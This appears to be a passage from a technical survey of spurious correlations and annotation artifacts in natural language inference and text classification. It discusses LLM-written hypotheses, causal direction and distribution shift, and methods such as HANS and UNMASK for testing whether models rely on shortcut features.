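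A newer dataset about Southeast Asian cultures may have avoided these artifacts, but the evidence so far is weak. *SEA-NLI* (2026) reports hypothesis-only F1 scores of 21% to 29%, below the 33.3% expected from guessing, and concludes that the dataset is robust to simple artifacts. But the test apparently used general-purpose language models that had not been trained on the dataset's hypotheses, so they had no chance to learn its writers' habits. Training can raise such scores a lot. On GoldenSwag, a multiple-choice test, models did relatively poorly when prompted with the answer options alone, but *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that a model trained on the options alone chose the right one 93% of the time without seeing the question. Training a hypothesis-only classifier on SEA-NLI would test for artifacts more reliably.

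### Language models as writers

Language models can now write hypotheses in place of crowdworkers, but their hypotheses make the label easier to predict. Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral nearly the same instructions as the SNLI workers and had them write new hypotheses for about a third of the training captions. They then trained classifiers based on BERT, a small language model, to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. Accuracy was 86% to 96% on the machine-written data, compared with 72% on SNLI.

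They also tested each classifier on the other writers' sentences. Proebsting and Poliak (2024), in *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, give the results in full:

| Classifier trained on hypotheses by | Tested on people's | Tested on Llama 2's | Tested on Mistral's | Tested on GPT-4's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (SNLI) | 72% | 70% | 65% | 88% |
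| Llama 2 | 58% | 91% | 70% | 81% |
| Mistral | 51% | 77% | 86% | 72% |
| GPT-4 | 65% | 73% | 68% | 96% |

The classifier trained on people's sentences scored higher on GPT-4's sentences (88%) than on people's (72%). GPT-4's sentences seem to have contained many of the same patterns as the crowdworkers' sentences, but more consistently. They also had other patterns, since the classifier trained on them scored only 65% on people's sentences. The higher score seems specific to GPT-4, because the classifier trained on people's sentences did slightly worse on sentences by Llama 2 and Mistral than on SNLI.

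GPT-4 might have seen SNLI during training, which could explain the similarity. Proebsting and Poliak found little overlap in wording between the machine-written and human hypotheses for the same caption and label, so GPT-4 was at least not copying the human ones.

The models reused phrases far more than people did. "Swimming in a pool" appears in more than 10,000 of GPT-4's contradictions, which is over a fifth of them if a third of its 133,629 training pairs are contradictions. Mistral used "sitting on a bench" more than 10,000 times. A simple classifier given only the ten most informative words scored above 60% on each of the machine-written datasets, but on SNLI it barely beat guessing the most common label. Some of the words that gave away the label, such as "catch" in Llama 2's neutral sentences and "couch" in Mistral's contradictions, came straight from the prompt, whose example had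 influenced the crowdworkers in a similar way.

Checking the labels would not have revealed any of this, because the dataset with the most accurate labels was also the easiest to classify without the premise. When Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each dataset by hand, they agreed with 94.3% of GPT-4's labels and 92.7% of SNLI's.

### Newer evidence on synthetic training data

GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B date from 2023, but newer synthetic data shows similar signs. *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs* (2026) describes a generated set of responses that range from cold to warm on a five-point scale. The warmest response was longer than the coldest in 79.5% of cases, by 7.7 words on average. A classifier using only seven simple counts, such as the number of words, sentences and punctuation marks, sorted responses into three levels of warmth with 65.6% accuracy,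 about twice the accuracy of guessing.

In *So let's replace this phrase with insult...* (2025), language models wrote toxic versions of texts to train systems that remove toxic language. One model, Qwen3-32B, used a single swear word more than 15,000 times, over twice as often as the most common term in the human data. Systems trained on the synthetic texts all did worse than the one trained on human data, and the researchers attributed this mainly to the narrow vocabulary.

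Naming the category in the instructions for generating synthetic text can greatly affect a classifier's score. *When Does Synthetic Patent Data Help?* (2026) tested this by removing the category's name from the instructions for generating patent texts but leaving in the example patents. One classifier, ModernBERT, then scored only 5% of what it had scored when the instructions named the category. The score of another, BERT-for-Patents, didn't collapse. ModernBERT may have been relying on words that the generator took from the category's name. But the generator may also have written less relevant patents without the name, and the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

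*Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics* (Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares, 2026) compares human-written and machine-written texts on several tasks. The synthetic sentiment and emotion examples were generally easier for classifiers to learn, but less useful for training. On a human-written test with five levels of sentiment, classifiers trained on synthetic data reached 38% to 43% accuracy, compared with 58% for those trained on human data. Repetitive writing habits tied to the label would produce this pattern, but so would wrong labels or unrealistic reviews.

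*Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (Zhang and Pavlick, 2025) provides the main evidence against the view that synthetic data makes shortcuts worse. Zhang and Pavlick trained a Llama 2 model to write MNLI-style pairs from a prompt that stated the label first. They expected this to strengthen the word-overlap shortcut, in which a model predicts entailment because every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. Full overlap rose from 1.6% to 3.9% of entailments, but it also roughly doubled among the other labels. As a result, the share of fully overlapping pairs that were entailments barely changed, from 90% in the original data to 92% in the synthetic data.

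Zhang and Pavlick then trained inference models on the synthetic pairs and tested them on HANS, a set of pairs designed to detect models that use such shortcuts. They had expected scores to rise on MNLI and fall on HANS, but saw this clearly for only one of six starting models. When they chose synthetic pairs so that overlap always meant entailment, accuracy on the HANS pairs that contradict the shortcut fell towards zero. Models can therefore learn the shortcut from synthetic data, but the original synthetic pairs weren't biased enough to produce it reliably.

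These results may look so different from Proebsting and Poliak's because the two models learned the task in different ways. Zhang and Pavlick's generator had trained on MNLI, so it had hundreds of thousands of human examples to imitate. GPT-4 had only instructions and an example, which may be why it kept writing about swimming pools. This explanation is only a guess, since the studies also measured different features, but it would be worth checking the vocabulary of any dataset that a model wrote from a label and a short prompt.

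### Whether every informative word is suspect

A mention of a cat or a swimming pool is obviously poor evidence of contradiction. It is harder to say what makes such a correlation spurious, and whether the same is true of a word like "amazing" in a film review. Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) argue in *Competency Problems* that in a task that requires understanding language, every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious, including the one for "amazing". They call a task a "competency problem" if no simple feature is informative by itself, so that with two labels P(label | word) = 0.5 for every word.

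Gardner and colleagues reason that "amazing" can appear in a negated sentence, a sarcastic one or a quotation, and that a competent reader takes this into account. A model that reacts to the word alone has learned only how often reviewers use it in praise. They accept that this is useful to someone who only wants to classify reviews accurately, but not that it shows a machine understands how people express sentiment.

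They also give a simple model of how annotators create artifacts. Someone draws an example from an unbiased pool. If it combines a certain word with the "wrong" label, they reject it with probability r and draw again. Half of the examples containing the word had each label to begin with. All of those with the matching label survive, along with a share 1 − r of the others, so in the finished dataset

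P(matching label | word) = 1 / (1 + (1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

With no rejection this is 50%. With r = 8/9 it is exactly 90%, the same as keeping one in nine of the non-matching texts in the two-cue example. Gardner and colleagues don't claim that people really write this way, only that the results look similar. In their model, a writer's habit is a kind of selection among all the sentences the person could have written. This is another reason it is so hard to tell habit and selection apart from the texts alone.

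Collecting more data in the same way doesn't help, because the formula doesn't contain the size of the dataset. It only makes the artifact easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues measure this with

z = (p̂ − p₀) / √(p₀(1 − p₀) / n)

where n is the number of times the word occurs, p̂ is the share of those occurrences that have a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word were uninformative. Suppose there are two equally common labels and a word occurs with the positive one 55% of the time. After 100 occurrences z is 1, which could easily be chance. After 10,000 it is 10, which could not.

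In SNLI the test flags many words that a ranking by pointwise mutual information would miss, because they are common and only slightly unbalanced. By this test, "to" and "for" are the strongest signs of a neutral hypothesis. Models seem to pick up these weaker correlations too. When Gardner and colleagues gave a trained SNLI model only one word as input, the predicted probability of a label was 8 to 15 percentage points higher for words with high z for that label than for words with low z. One-word inputs are unnatural, so the effect may differ in full sentences.

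Using more annotators helps if their habits differ enough to cancel out, but it helps less with habits they share. The SNLI annotators may have shared some habits because they had all read the same example about the dogs.

### Pizza and sushi

Eisenstein replied that being informative about the label and having an effect on it are different properties, and that a word can have either without the other. Suppose that reviewers in some dataset tend to like pizza and dislike sushi. Eisenstein gives the four combinations these probabilities:

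| | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|
| Pizza | (1 + α) / 4 | (1 − α) / 4 |
| Sushi | (1 − α) / 4 | (1 + α) / 4 |

With α = 0.8, 90% of the reviews are either positive about pizza or negative about sushi, so the food predicts the label as well as the spurious feature does in the two-cue example. But the food doesn't affect the label, and α could be negative in a town where people prefer sushi to pizza.

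The opposite case needs a more contrived example. Suppose half of the positive reviews say the food "is great" and half say it "isn't disappointing", while half of the negative reviews say it "is disappointing" and half say it "isn't great". Each of these words occurs equally often with both labels, so they would all pass Gardner and colleagues' test, even though changing "is" to "isn't" always reverses the sentiment.

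Real reviewers don't balance their phrasing like this, so "great" predicts a positive review. Eisenstein objects that this can happen without anyone being biased. Collecting equal numbers of reviews for all four combinations of food and sentiment would remove the link between the two, but "delicious" would still be informative because of what it means. The correlation with pizza depends on who wrote the reviews, whereas the one with "delicious" would mostly disappear only if people began to use the word differently. When a model is used on new data, a change in who writes the reviews is much more likely than a change in how people use the word.

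Eisenstein's distinction is more useful for building a working classifier, because treating "delicious" and "pizza" alike would discard much of the evidence about sentiment. The z test can still list candidates for someone who knows the task to judge. *UNMASK* (2026) uses a language model for part of that work, prompting it to propose surface patterns that the task doesn't logically require.

Neither view settles the case of negation. In Eisenstein's example, "isn't" affects the sentiment as much as "great" does, and whether either word is informative depends on how reviewers phrase things. He concludes that singling out negation needs further justification, and suggests that this might come from comparing many tasks, because a word should ideally be informative about only a few kinds of label. For SNLI and MNLI, there is a more direct reason to single out negation, which is that the link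 between "not" and contradiction comes from the writing task.

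## Predicting which changes in the data will hurt the model

Relying on a spurious feature hurts a model only if the feature's relationship to the label changes. To predict the damage, it therefore helps to ask which factor of the joint distribution is likely to change between training and use. By the principle of independent causal mechanisms, P(X) and P(Y | X) can change separately in a causal task, while P(Y) and P(X | Y) can change separately in an anticausal one.

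### Three kinds of shift

*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) gives compact definitions of the standard kinds:

- Covariate shift: P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same.
- Label shift: P(Y) changes and P(X | Y) stays the same.
- Concept shift: the link between text and label changes. Either P(Y | X) changes while P(X) stays the same, or P(X | Y) changes while P(Y) stays the same.

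Real changes often combine these. For the company that checks summaries with an MNLI model, P(X | Y) changes because the text is written differently from MNLI's, and the share of contradictions, P(Y), probably changes too.

| What changes | Causal task | Anticausal task |
|---|---|---|
| The mix of texts | Covariate shift. The best predictor stays the same. | The change usually comes from the labels or the writing, so the best predictor changes too. |
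| The label frequencies | The change usually comes from the texts or the labelling. | Label shift. The best predictor changes, but Bayes' rule can correct for it. |
| How people label or write | Concept shift. Readers apply a new standard. | Concept shift. Writers have new habits. |

Von Kügelgen, Mey and Loog (2019), in *Semi-Generative Modelling*, explain why covariate shift is associated with causal tasks. If the label and the setting both affect the text, someone who has read the text can still learn about the label from the setting. For example, "not" suggests contradiction much more strongly when an MNLI crowdworker wrote it than when it appears in a company's summary. P(Y | X) therefore differs between the two settings, so the change isn't covariate shift. Filters that depend only on the text are an exception. Keeping only short reviews changes P(X) but not P(Y | X), whether the text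 or the label came first.

Label shift is associated with anticausal tasks, as in the earlier example of contradictions becoming rarer. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* gives a medical example, in which a pandemic raises the probability that a patient with given symptoms has the disease.

The kind of shift also affects which data can help the model adapt. In *On causality in domain adaptation and semi-supervised learning*, Wu, Gong and colleagues (2022) analysed a model trained on labelled examples from the old setting and unlabelled ones from the new setting. In a causal task where readers have changed how they label, their theory predicts that neither kind of data helps, however much there is. In an anticausal task, the unlabelled texts can help even after the writing has changed, but only if their distribution is enough to determine how people write for each label. Wu and colleagues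 note that mixtures of yes/no variables generally fail this condition. Word-presence features, such as whether a text contains "not", are yes/no variables.

### When writers work from the label

In the anticausal version of the two-cue task, the cue agrees with the label 75% of the time and the feature, which comes from the writers' habit, 90% of the time. The two are independent given the label, so the probabilities multiply. Out of 1,000 training texts:

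| | Feature agrees with label | Feature disagrees |
|---|---|---|
| Cue agrees with label | 675 | 75 |
| Cue disagrees | 225 | 25 |

A predictor has a real choice only in the 300 texts where the cue and the feature point to different labels. The feature is right in 225 of them, so the most accurate predictor always follows the feature and scores 90%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer in terms of log-odds:

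log [ P(Y = +1 | G, S) / P(Y = −1 | G, S) ] = G × log 3 + S × log 9

Since log 9 is twice log 3, the feature counts exactly twice as much as the cue and always outvotes it.

If the writers' habit changes, a predictor that follows the feature is right exactly as often as the feature agrees with the label:

| Agreement between feature and label in use | Accuracy when following the feature | Accuracy when following the cue |
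|---|---|---|
| 90% | 90% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 75% |
| 10% | 10% | 75% |

Ignoring the feature lowers accuracy by 15 percentage points if nothing changes and raises it by 65 if the link reverses. The two strategies are equally accurate at 75% agreement, so someone choosing between them needs only a rough idea of how much the habit might weaken.

The model's confidence also becomes misleading. When the cue and the feature point to the same label, that label is correct for 96% of the training texts (675 in 700). If the cue later matches the label in only 10% of texts, the model still gives a probability of 96% when the two agree, but it is right only 25% of the time.

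A pure label shift does much less damage here. Suppose the writers keep their habits but +1 becomes rare, at 10% of texts. Following the feature still gives 90% accuracy. A predictor that used Bayes' rule with the new frequencies would choose +1 only when both the cue and the feature indicate it, and would score 94.5%, so not adapting loses 4.5 points. For this task, a change in how people write is therefore the greater concern.

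### When readers respond only to the meaning

Now suppose that readers label existing texts by the cue alone, again agreeing with it 75% of the time. The feature matches the cue in 90% of texts, perhaps because people who have something critical to say tend to use more negation. The feature then agrees with the label whenever it matches the cue and the label does too, or when neither matches the cue:

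0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.70

The feature predicts the label 70% of the time by itself, but it adds nothing once the cue is known. The cue and the feature conflict in 100 of every 1,000 texts, and the label matches the cue in 75 of those. The best predictor ignores the feature and is right 75% of the time.

If the link reverses, so that the feature matches the cue in only 10% of texts, the accuracy of a predictor that followed the feature would fall from 70% to 30%, while the best predictor would stay at 75%. This is a covariate shift because only the mix of texts has changed. Veitch and colleagues prove a guarantee for predictors whose output would not change if the feature changed, but here ordinary training would produce such a predictor anyway, given enough data and a model able to read the cue.

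*Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues, 2020) reaches the same result for linear regression. When two features share a common cause and only one of them affects the label, the other gets a weight of zero on average. In the anticausal version, where the label causes that feature instead, both features get some weight unless the label fully determines the feature it causes.

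An analyst monitoring only unlabelled texts could not tell the harmful reversal from the harmless one. In the anticausal example, the cue and the feature point the same way in 70% of training texts and 30% of texts after the reversal, while in the causal example the figure falls from 90% to 10%. The change is larger in the causal example, where the reversal does not hurt the best predictor, so the analyst has to know how the labels arose to interpret it.

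### What removes the protection

The causal direction protects a model only if the feature adds no information about the label beyond what the text's meaning provides. Selecting which texts to include can break this condition. In the causal version of the two-cue task from the first section, selection produced the same proportions as in the anticausal version, so the best predictor again follows the feature and scores 90%. That predictor would score 50% on the original, unfiltered texts.

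Confounding can also break it when a hidden variable influences both the cue and the label, and its influence on the label bypasses the text's meaning. A hidden variable that influences only the cue and the feature, as in Kaushik and colleagues' model, is harmless. In the example of helpfulness votes, the type of product influences both tone and votes, so tone predicts votes even for someone who has judged the content perfectly. A model that learned this association would make mistakes on a site where buyers of books and clothing wrote in the same tone.

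A model may not read the meaning well enough to do without the feature, even when the feature adds nothing in principle. Suppose that in the causal example the model identifies the cue correctly only 80% of the time, with errors unrelated to the feature. Its reading of the cue then predicts the label with 65% accuracy, compared with 70% for the feature. When the two conflict, the feature is more likely to match the true cue, so the best available strategy is to follow the feature. The accuracy of this strategy falls to 30% after the reversal.

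The labelling of the full text, P(Y | X), did not change in that calculation, but P(Y | what the model extracts) did. When a model discards information, covariate shift can therefore become a worse shift, in which the relationship between the extracted features and the label also changes. *Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* points out that label shift remains label shift after this kind of simplification. If the texts for each label keep the same distribution, so does any summary of them.

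Kaushik and colleagues derive the corresponding weights for linear regression. With both features scaled to variance 1, a correlation of ρ between them, a true effect of a, and a reading error of variance v on the genuine feature, their formulas simplify to:

Weight on the genuine feature = a(1 − ρ²) / (1 + v − ρ²)

Weight on the spurious feature = aρv / (1 + v − ρ²)

With no reading error, the genuine feature gets weight a and the spurious one gets 0. With ρ = 0.8 and v = 1, the weights are about 0.26a and 0.59a, so the spurious feature gets more than twice as much weight. Kaushik and colleagues argue that a network's imperfect representation of a text acts like reading error. They call the analysis speculative, and the errors in real representations are unlikely to be this simple.

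Limited data creates a similar problem. In a sample of 50 texts from the causal example, the cue and the feature would conflict in about five. If they conflict in exactly five, there is about a 10% chance that the feature will match the label more often than the cue does in those texts. Covariate shift can also expose a model to kinds of input that were scarce in its training data. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives the example of training on photographs of cats and dogs and testing on cartoons. The right answers haven't changed, but the model has had little opportunity to learn them for cartoons.

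### Features that are easier to learn

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* that ordinary training can make a model rely on a spurious feature even when the genuine feature predicts the label perfectly. They gave a linear model 300 numbers per example. One was the label itself, one was a spurious feature that agreed with the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and the other 298 were noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly, but its accuracy was below 40% on data where the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

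The model had used the spurious feature for the examples where it agreed with the label and memorised the exceptions from their noise. It correctly classified roughly 90% of new examples in which the feature agreed with the label and 30% of the others. Puli and colleagues trace this to a known tendency of gradient-based training. When many linear models fit the data perfectly, training moves towards the one that clears a fixed margin on every example with the smallest weights. This favours features on a larger scale, because they need smaller weights. They prove that the resulting model depends more on the spurious feature than on the perfect one if the spurious feature's scale is large enough, there are enough noise inputs and there are few enough exceptions.

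Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, found a similar pattern with handwritten digits, represented so that a linear model could separate the classes perfectly. They added a spurious feature representing background colour and reversed its correlation with the label in the test data. Test accuracy was lower when the correlation in training had been stronger.

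A feature can be easy to learn for reasons other than scale. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) call a feature's ease of learning its availability, and separate it from how well the feature predicts the label. In one experiment, the genuine feature indicated the label 90% of the time and the spurious one 85%, but the spurious one was 64 times as large. Neural networks relied on the spurious feature more than a statistically optimal classifier would, and the excess was greater in deeper networks. In images of a circle and a square, a standard vision network relied too much on the larger shape even when it was the less predictive one.

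Hermann and colleagues found linear models relatively unbiased, which seems to conflict with the result of Puli and colleagues. The results probably differ because Hermann and colleagues used artificial inputs with no separate noise that a model could use to memorise exceptions. Text contains plenty of such noise, since most documents have some unusual combination of words. A negation word is also probably more available than the logical relation between two sentences, although neither study measured this. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) reports that a spurious feature became more available as its correlation with the label rose, so the two properties aren't fully separate in practice.

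### Tests on text and tables

Grunenwald and colleagues created spurious correlations by each of the three routes and measured how much the correlations hurt text classifiers. They class two of their tasks as causal: predicting whether readers found a book review helpful, and sorting news into four topics. They class the third, telling thrillers from romances by their plot descriptions, as anticausal. The table gives accuracy under ordinary training, before and after the spurious correlation is completely reversed.

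| Source of the correlation | Helpfulness (causal) | News topic (causal) | Film genre (anticausal) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing to fit the label | 81% → 12% | 81% → 42% | 81% → 15% |
| Confounding | 87% → 50% | 86% → 24% | 74% → 62% |
| Selection | 84% → 54% | 93% → 76% | 79% → 21% |

Accuracy fell in all nine cases, and the causal tasks were not consistently safer, as the two-cue calculations predict. Words inserted according to the label carry extra information about it, whether the rest of the text causes the label or the label causes the text. Knowing the direction of the original task is therefore not enough to predict the damage. The analyst also needs to know how the particular feature became tied to the label.

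The sizes of the drops in performance are harder to interpret, because the strength of the inserted features and the number of classes also varied. No source of correlation did the most damage on every task. Grunenwald and colleagues trained only the last layer of each classifier, on top of a fixed language model, so a classifier with all its layers trained might behave differently.

They also weakened the genuine signal by adding wrong labels, and the more they weakened it, the more models trained in the ordinary way relied on the spurious feature. An experiment on short biographies similarly shows that a spurious feature does the most harm when the meaning of the text leaves the model unsure. The classifier chose between two professions, and gender predicted the profession in training, but this correlation was reversed in the test. Test accuracy averaged 28% for the five pairs of professions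 with the most similar meanings and 58% for the five least similar. It was 8% for attorney and paralegal, and 77% for rapper and paralegal.

One response is to use only features that cause the label. In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) tested this on 16 prediction tasks using tabular data on subjects such as health, employment and education. Models that used every available feature were more accurate than models restricted to causal features, both in the original setting and in new settings. The causal models also lost at least as much accuracy when moved to new settings.

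*A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization* (2025) replies that several of the chosen causal features had themselves changed their relationship to the outcome, and that some non-causal features were stable and therefore useful. If so, the study doesn't refute the theory, because the theory's assumptions did not hold. But it still shows the risk of relying on those assumptions without checking them. It is unclear how far the result applies to text, because text isn't divided into columns that someone can sort into causes and non-causes.

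### The survey of domain adaptation

Jin and colleagues checked published studies of domain adaptation for an effect of causal direction. They reasoned that in a causal task P(Y | X) should stay the same when the texts change, which should make adaptation easier. In the studies they collected, researchers trained a model on a large labelled dataset and then adapted it with a small labelled dataset from the new setting. The gain from adaptation is the adapted model's score on the new setting minus the unadapted model's score.

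| Type of task | Results | Mean gain | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 22 | 5.18 | 6.57 |
| Anticausal | 11 | 1.26 | 1.79 |

The difference between the means is statistically significant (p = 0.023), but the standard deviation exceeds the mean in both groups. If the gains were normally distributed, a randomly chosen causal result would exceed a randomly chosen anticausal one only about 72% of the time.

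The survey also measures the gain from adaptation, which is different from robustness. Suppose one model scores 60% in the new setting and 80% after adaptation, while another scores 85% and then 86%. The first gains 20 points and the second gains one, but the second was far more robust. A large gain may even be a sign that the unadapted model did badly. If P(Y | X) stayed the same and the original model had learned it well, adaptation would have little to improve. The larger gains in causal tasks could therefore come from models that had fitted the original texts too narrowly, the problem that Schölkopf and colleagues warned about in 2012.

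The prediction also depends on the type of adaptation. In the survey, adaptation with labelled examples works better in causal tasks, but in the theory of Wu and colleagues, unlabelled texts from the new setting help only in anticausal tasks. It is therefore too broad to conclude that adaptation in general works better in causal tasks.

The choice of studies may also have influenced the result. Jin and colleagues searched for papers by combining "domain adaptation" with the names of tasks. They left out translation studies of unfamiliar words, on the grounds that the causal mechanism might differ for such words. That is reasonable for testing what happens when the mechanism stays the same, but someone deploying a model can't exclude those cases. To find out whether a shift reduces performance less on causal tasks, a survey would need to compare each unadapted model's score in its original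 setting with its score in the new one.

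## Testing whether a trained model relies on the spurious feature

A correlation between a feature and the label in the training data does not show that a trained model relies on the feature. In the two-cue task, suppose one model always follows the spurious feature and another always follows the genuine cue. On data like the training data, the standard tests would give these results:

| Test | Model that follows the feature | Model that follows the cue |
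|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a separate classifier that sees only the feature | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy where the feature agrees with the label | 100% | 75% |
| Accuracy where the feature disagrees with the label | 0% | 75% |
| Predictions that change when someone flips only the feature | 100% | 0% |

The top row is the same for both models because it describes the dataset. The other rows distinguish the models, although results are rarely this clear with real text.

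### Classifiers given part of the input

The easiest test is to train a separate classifier on part of the input, as Gururangan and colleagues did with hypotheses alone. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Jaimes, 2025) reports that ELECTRA-Small, a small language model, scored 61.6% on SNLI from the hypothesis alone and 89.4% from both sentences. Jaimes argues that accuracy up to 61.6% probably comes from spurious correlations. But a model that sees both sentences may solve those same examples by comparing them. On at least 27.8% of all the examples, the model given both sentences was right and the hypothesis-only model was wrong, so the model given both must use the premise somehow.

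In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) tested whether a trained model relies only on clues in the hypothesis. They took SNLI examples that a simple or hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed. For the hypothesis that a girl is riding her ox in a desert, they changed the premise's setting from a green field to the Sahara, which turned a contradiction into an entailment. A model that relied only on the hypothesis would keep its old answer. RoBERTa, a language model trained on the ordinary SNLI data, averaged 73% on 300 such pairs, but only 42% on those that changed from neutral to entailment. Srikanth and Rudinger conclude that a strong hypothesis-only score is a warning that a model might ignore the premise, but not proof that it does. *Measuring and Improving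 Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) extended the approach to more tasks and found that some models do rely on part of the input, depending on the task and dataset.

A low score doesn't prove that the data is clean either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber, 2019) describes an experiment that put one code word in each premise and another in each hypothesis. Neither word revealed the label alone, but the two together determined it exactly. Word overlap is a naturally occurring example of the same problem, because a classifier has to see both sentences to measure it.

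A model may also do well on partial input because it has already learned the answer. In *Shortcuts or Memorisation?*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) removed the evidence passages from a set of biomedical yes/no questions. Language models kept 64% to 89% of their above-chance performance, even though a classifier trained on the questions alone had found no useful clues in them.

### Accuracy by label and feature

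Average accuracy is a poor measure of how a model performs on rare combinations of label and spurious feature. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) describes an MNLI split in which 76% of the training examples with a negation word are contradictions. The entailments and neutral pairs with negation make up only 1.7% of the data, so a model that called every hypothesis with negation a contradiction, but was otherwise perfect, would still score 98.3%.

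Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, measured accuracy separately for each combination of label and spurious feature. The lowest of these is the worst-group accuracy. For BERT, *UNMASK* reports 85% average accuracy on MNLI but 62% on the worst group, neutral pairs with negation. That group has only 87 test examples, so the 95% margin of error is roughly ±10 points.

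A group can also have low accuracy because its examples are harder. Joshi and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large only on MNLI pairs with high word overlap, with equal numbers of each label, so that overlap did not predict the label. The model still did poorly on entailments with low overlap, which often require background knowledge, such as that northern Canada is cold. It therefore helps to check which wrong labels the model predicts. If it relies on negation, its errors on neutral pairs with "not" should mostly be predictions of contradiction.

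### Challenge sets

A challenge set contains examples on which a suspected shortcut gives the wrong answer. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) introduced HANS, which tests whether models rely on three shortcuts for predicting entailment. The last two columns give accuracy on the HANS pairs that are not entailments, averaged over three training runs in *UNMASK*.

| Shortcut: predict entailment if the hypothesis… | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT | RoBERTa |
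|---|---|---|---|---|
| uses only words from the premise | The doctor was paid by the actor | The doctor paid the actor | 10% | 81% |
| is an unbroken run of words from the premise | The doctor near the actor danced | The actor danced | 1% | 30% |
| is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran | The artist slept | 5% | 41% |

Half of the examples in HANS are real entailments, so a model that relies on the shortcuts labels them correctly. BERT gets nearly all of these right and almost all of the rest wrong, which gives it an overall score of 52%, about the same as guessing.

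A model that fails HANS may be relying on a shortcut, but it may also fail for other reasons. Joshi and colleagues compared results on HANS with results on MNLI pairs in which more than 80% of the hypothesis's words also appear in the premise. On non-entailment pairs, RoBERTa-large scored 56.2% on HANS and 93.6% on MNLI, while BERT scored 12.9% and 82.5%. Some of the HANS failures may come from unfamiliar grammar, because HANS uses constructions, such as the passive voice, that are rare in MNLI. The MNLI scores may also overstate the models' ability, because many of those pairs probably contain a "not" that reveals the answer.

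### Edits that change only the feature

When a feature has no bearing on the correct answer, the most direct test is to change only that feature. Sakib, Zhu and Uzuner (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Steering*, asked Llama 3.1 8B whether hospital discharge notes showed each of 16 diseases, and changed only the word that gave the patient's gender. They chose diseases for which they judged gender irrelevant to the diagnosis. The answer changed in 9.7% to 53.5% of cases, depending on the disease, and changed most often for hypertension.

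The researchers put the gender word in the prompt and left the note unchanged, so the two may sometimes have conflicted. To know how much of the effect is specific to gender, an analyst would also need to see how often other one-word changes alter the answer. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026), which tests language models that look for errors in other systems' work, recommends measuring accuracy as well. A model that depends on a cue can do worse when someone moves the cue, even if its answer doesn't follow the cue to its new position.

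### Features that are needed but do not settle the answer

Negation is a harder case, because removing "not" often changes the correct label. In symbols, the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency that Joshi and colleagues use are, for a feature value s and a label y:

Necessity = P(Y(S ≠ s) ≠ y | S = s, Y = y)

Sufficiency = P(Y(S = s) = y | S ≠ s, Y ≠ y)

Here Y(S = s) is the label the text would have if someone set the feature to s and left the rest unchanged. Both probabilities depend on the rest of the text, so Joshi and colleagues average them over many texts. They suggest estimating the probabilities by having a language model replace the feature with other plausible words and asking people to label the results.

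Word overlap also tends to be necessary but not sufficient for entailment. "The doctor was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the doctor". Replacing "doctor" with "guard" in the second sentence lowers the overlap and breaks the entailment. A model may change its answer after this edit because the entailment no longer holds, so the change doesn't show that the model relies on overlap.

To test whether a model treats a word like "not" as sufficient, the analyst has to keep the word and change the rest of the text so that the correct label changes. But this introduces other features, which is why HANS and the MNLI pairs can give such different results. The analyst can instead remove the word without changing the label. In the clinic example, "The clinic did not open in August" could become "The clinic stayed shut in August".

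Finding the feature in a model's internal representation doesn't prove that the model relies on the spurious correlation either. Joshi and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect features from these representations. After they balanced the training data, an irrelevant punctuation mark became much harder to extract, while word overlap remained about as easy. A model must track overlap or negation to compare two sentences properly, so a probe can find these features in a good model too.

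### How UNMASK combines the tests

*UNMASK*, by Ravuru and Srivastava, automates the whole process from finding patterns to testing them. For MNLI it works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads batches of 40 training pairs without their labels and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a short Python rule that is either true or false for any pair. This produced 625 candidates from a sample of 5,000 pairs.
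2. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether each rule matches its description, and GPT-4o repairs faulty ones. After the removal of duplicates, 172 rules remained.
3. Statistical tests look for rules that are associated with a label, with a correction for the large number of tests. The association must also hold in the 30% of the sample held out for validation. A score that combines strength, frequency and precision then picks the top ten.
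4. A screening test takes pairs that have the pattern but not the associated label. If the model relies on the pattern, it should predict that label more often here than on pairs without the pattern. All ten patterns passed for both BERT and RoBERTa.
5. GPT-4o rewrites pairs to remove the pattern while keeping the label. The Python rule confirms that the pattern is gone, and Qwen3-32B works out the label without knowing what it should be.
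6. The final test measures the average change in the model's probability for the associated label. The pattern counts as used if the probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and the fall is statistically significant (p < 0.01).

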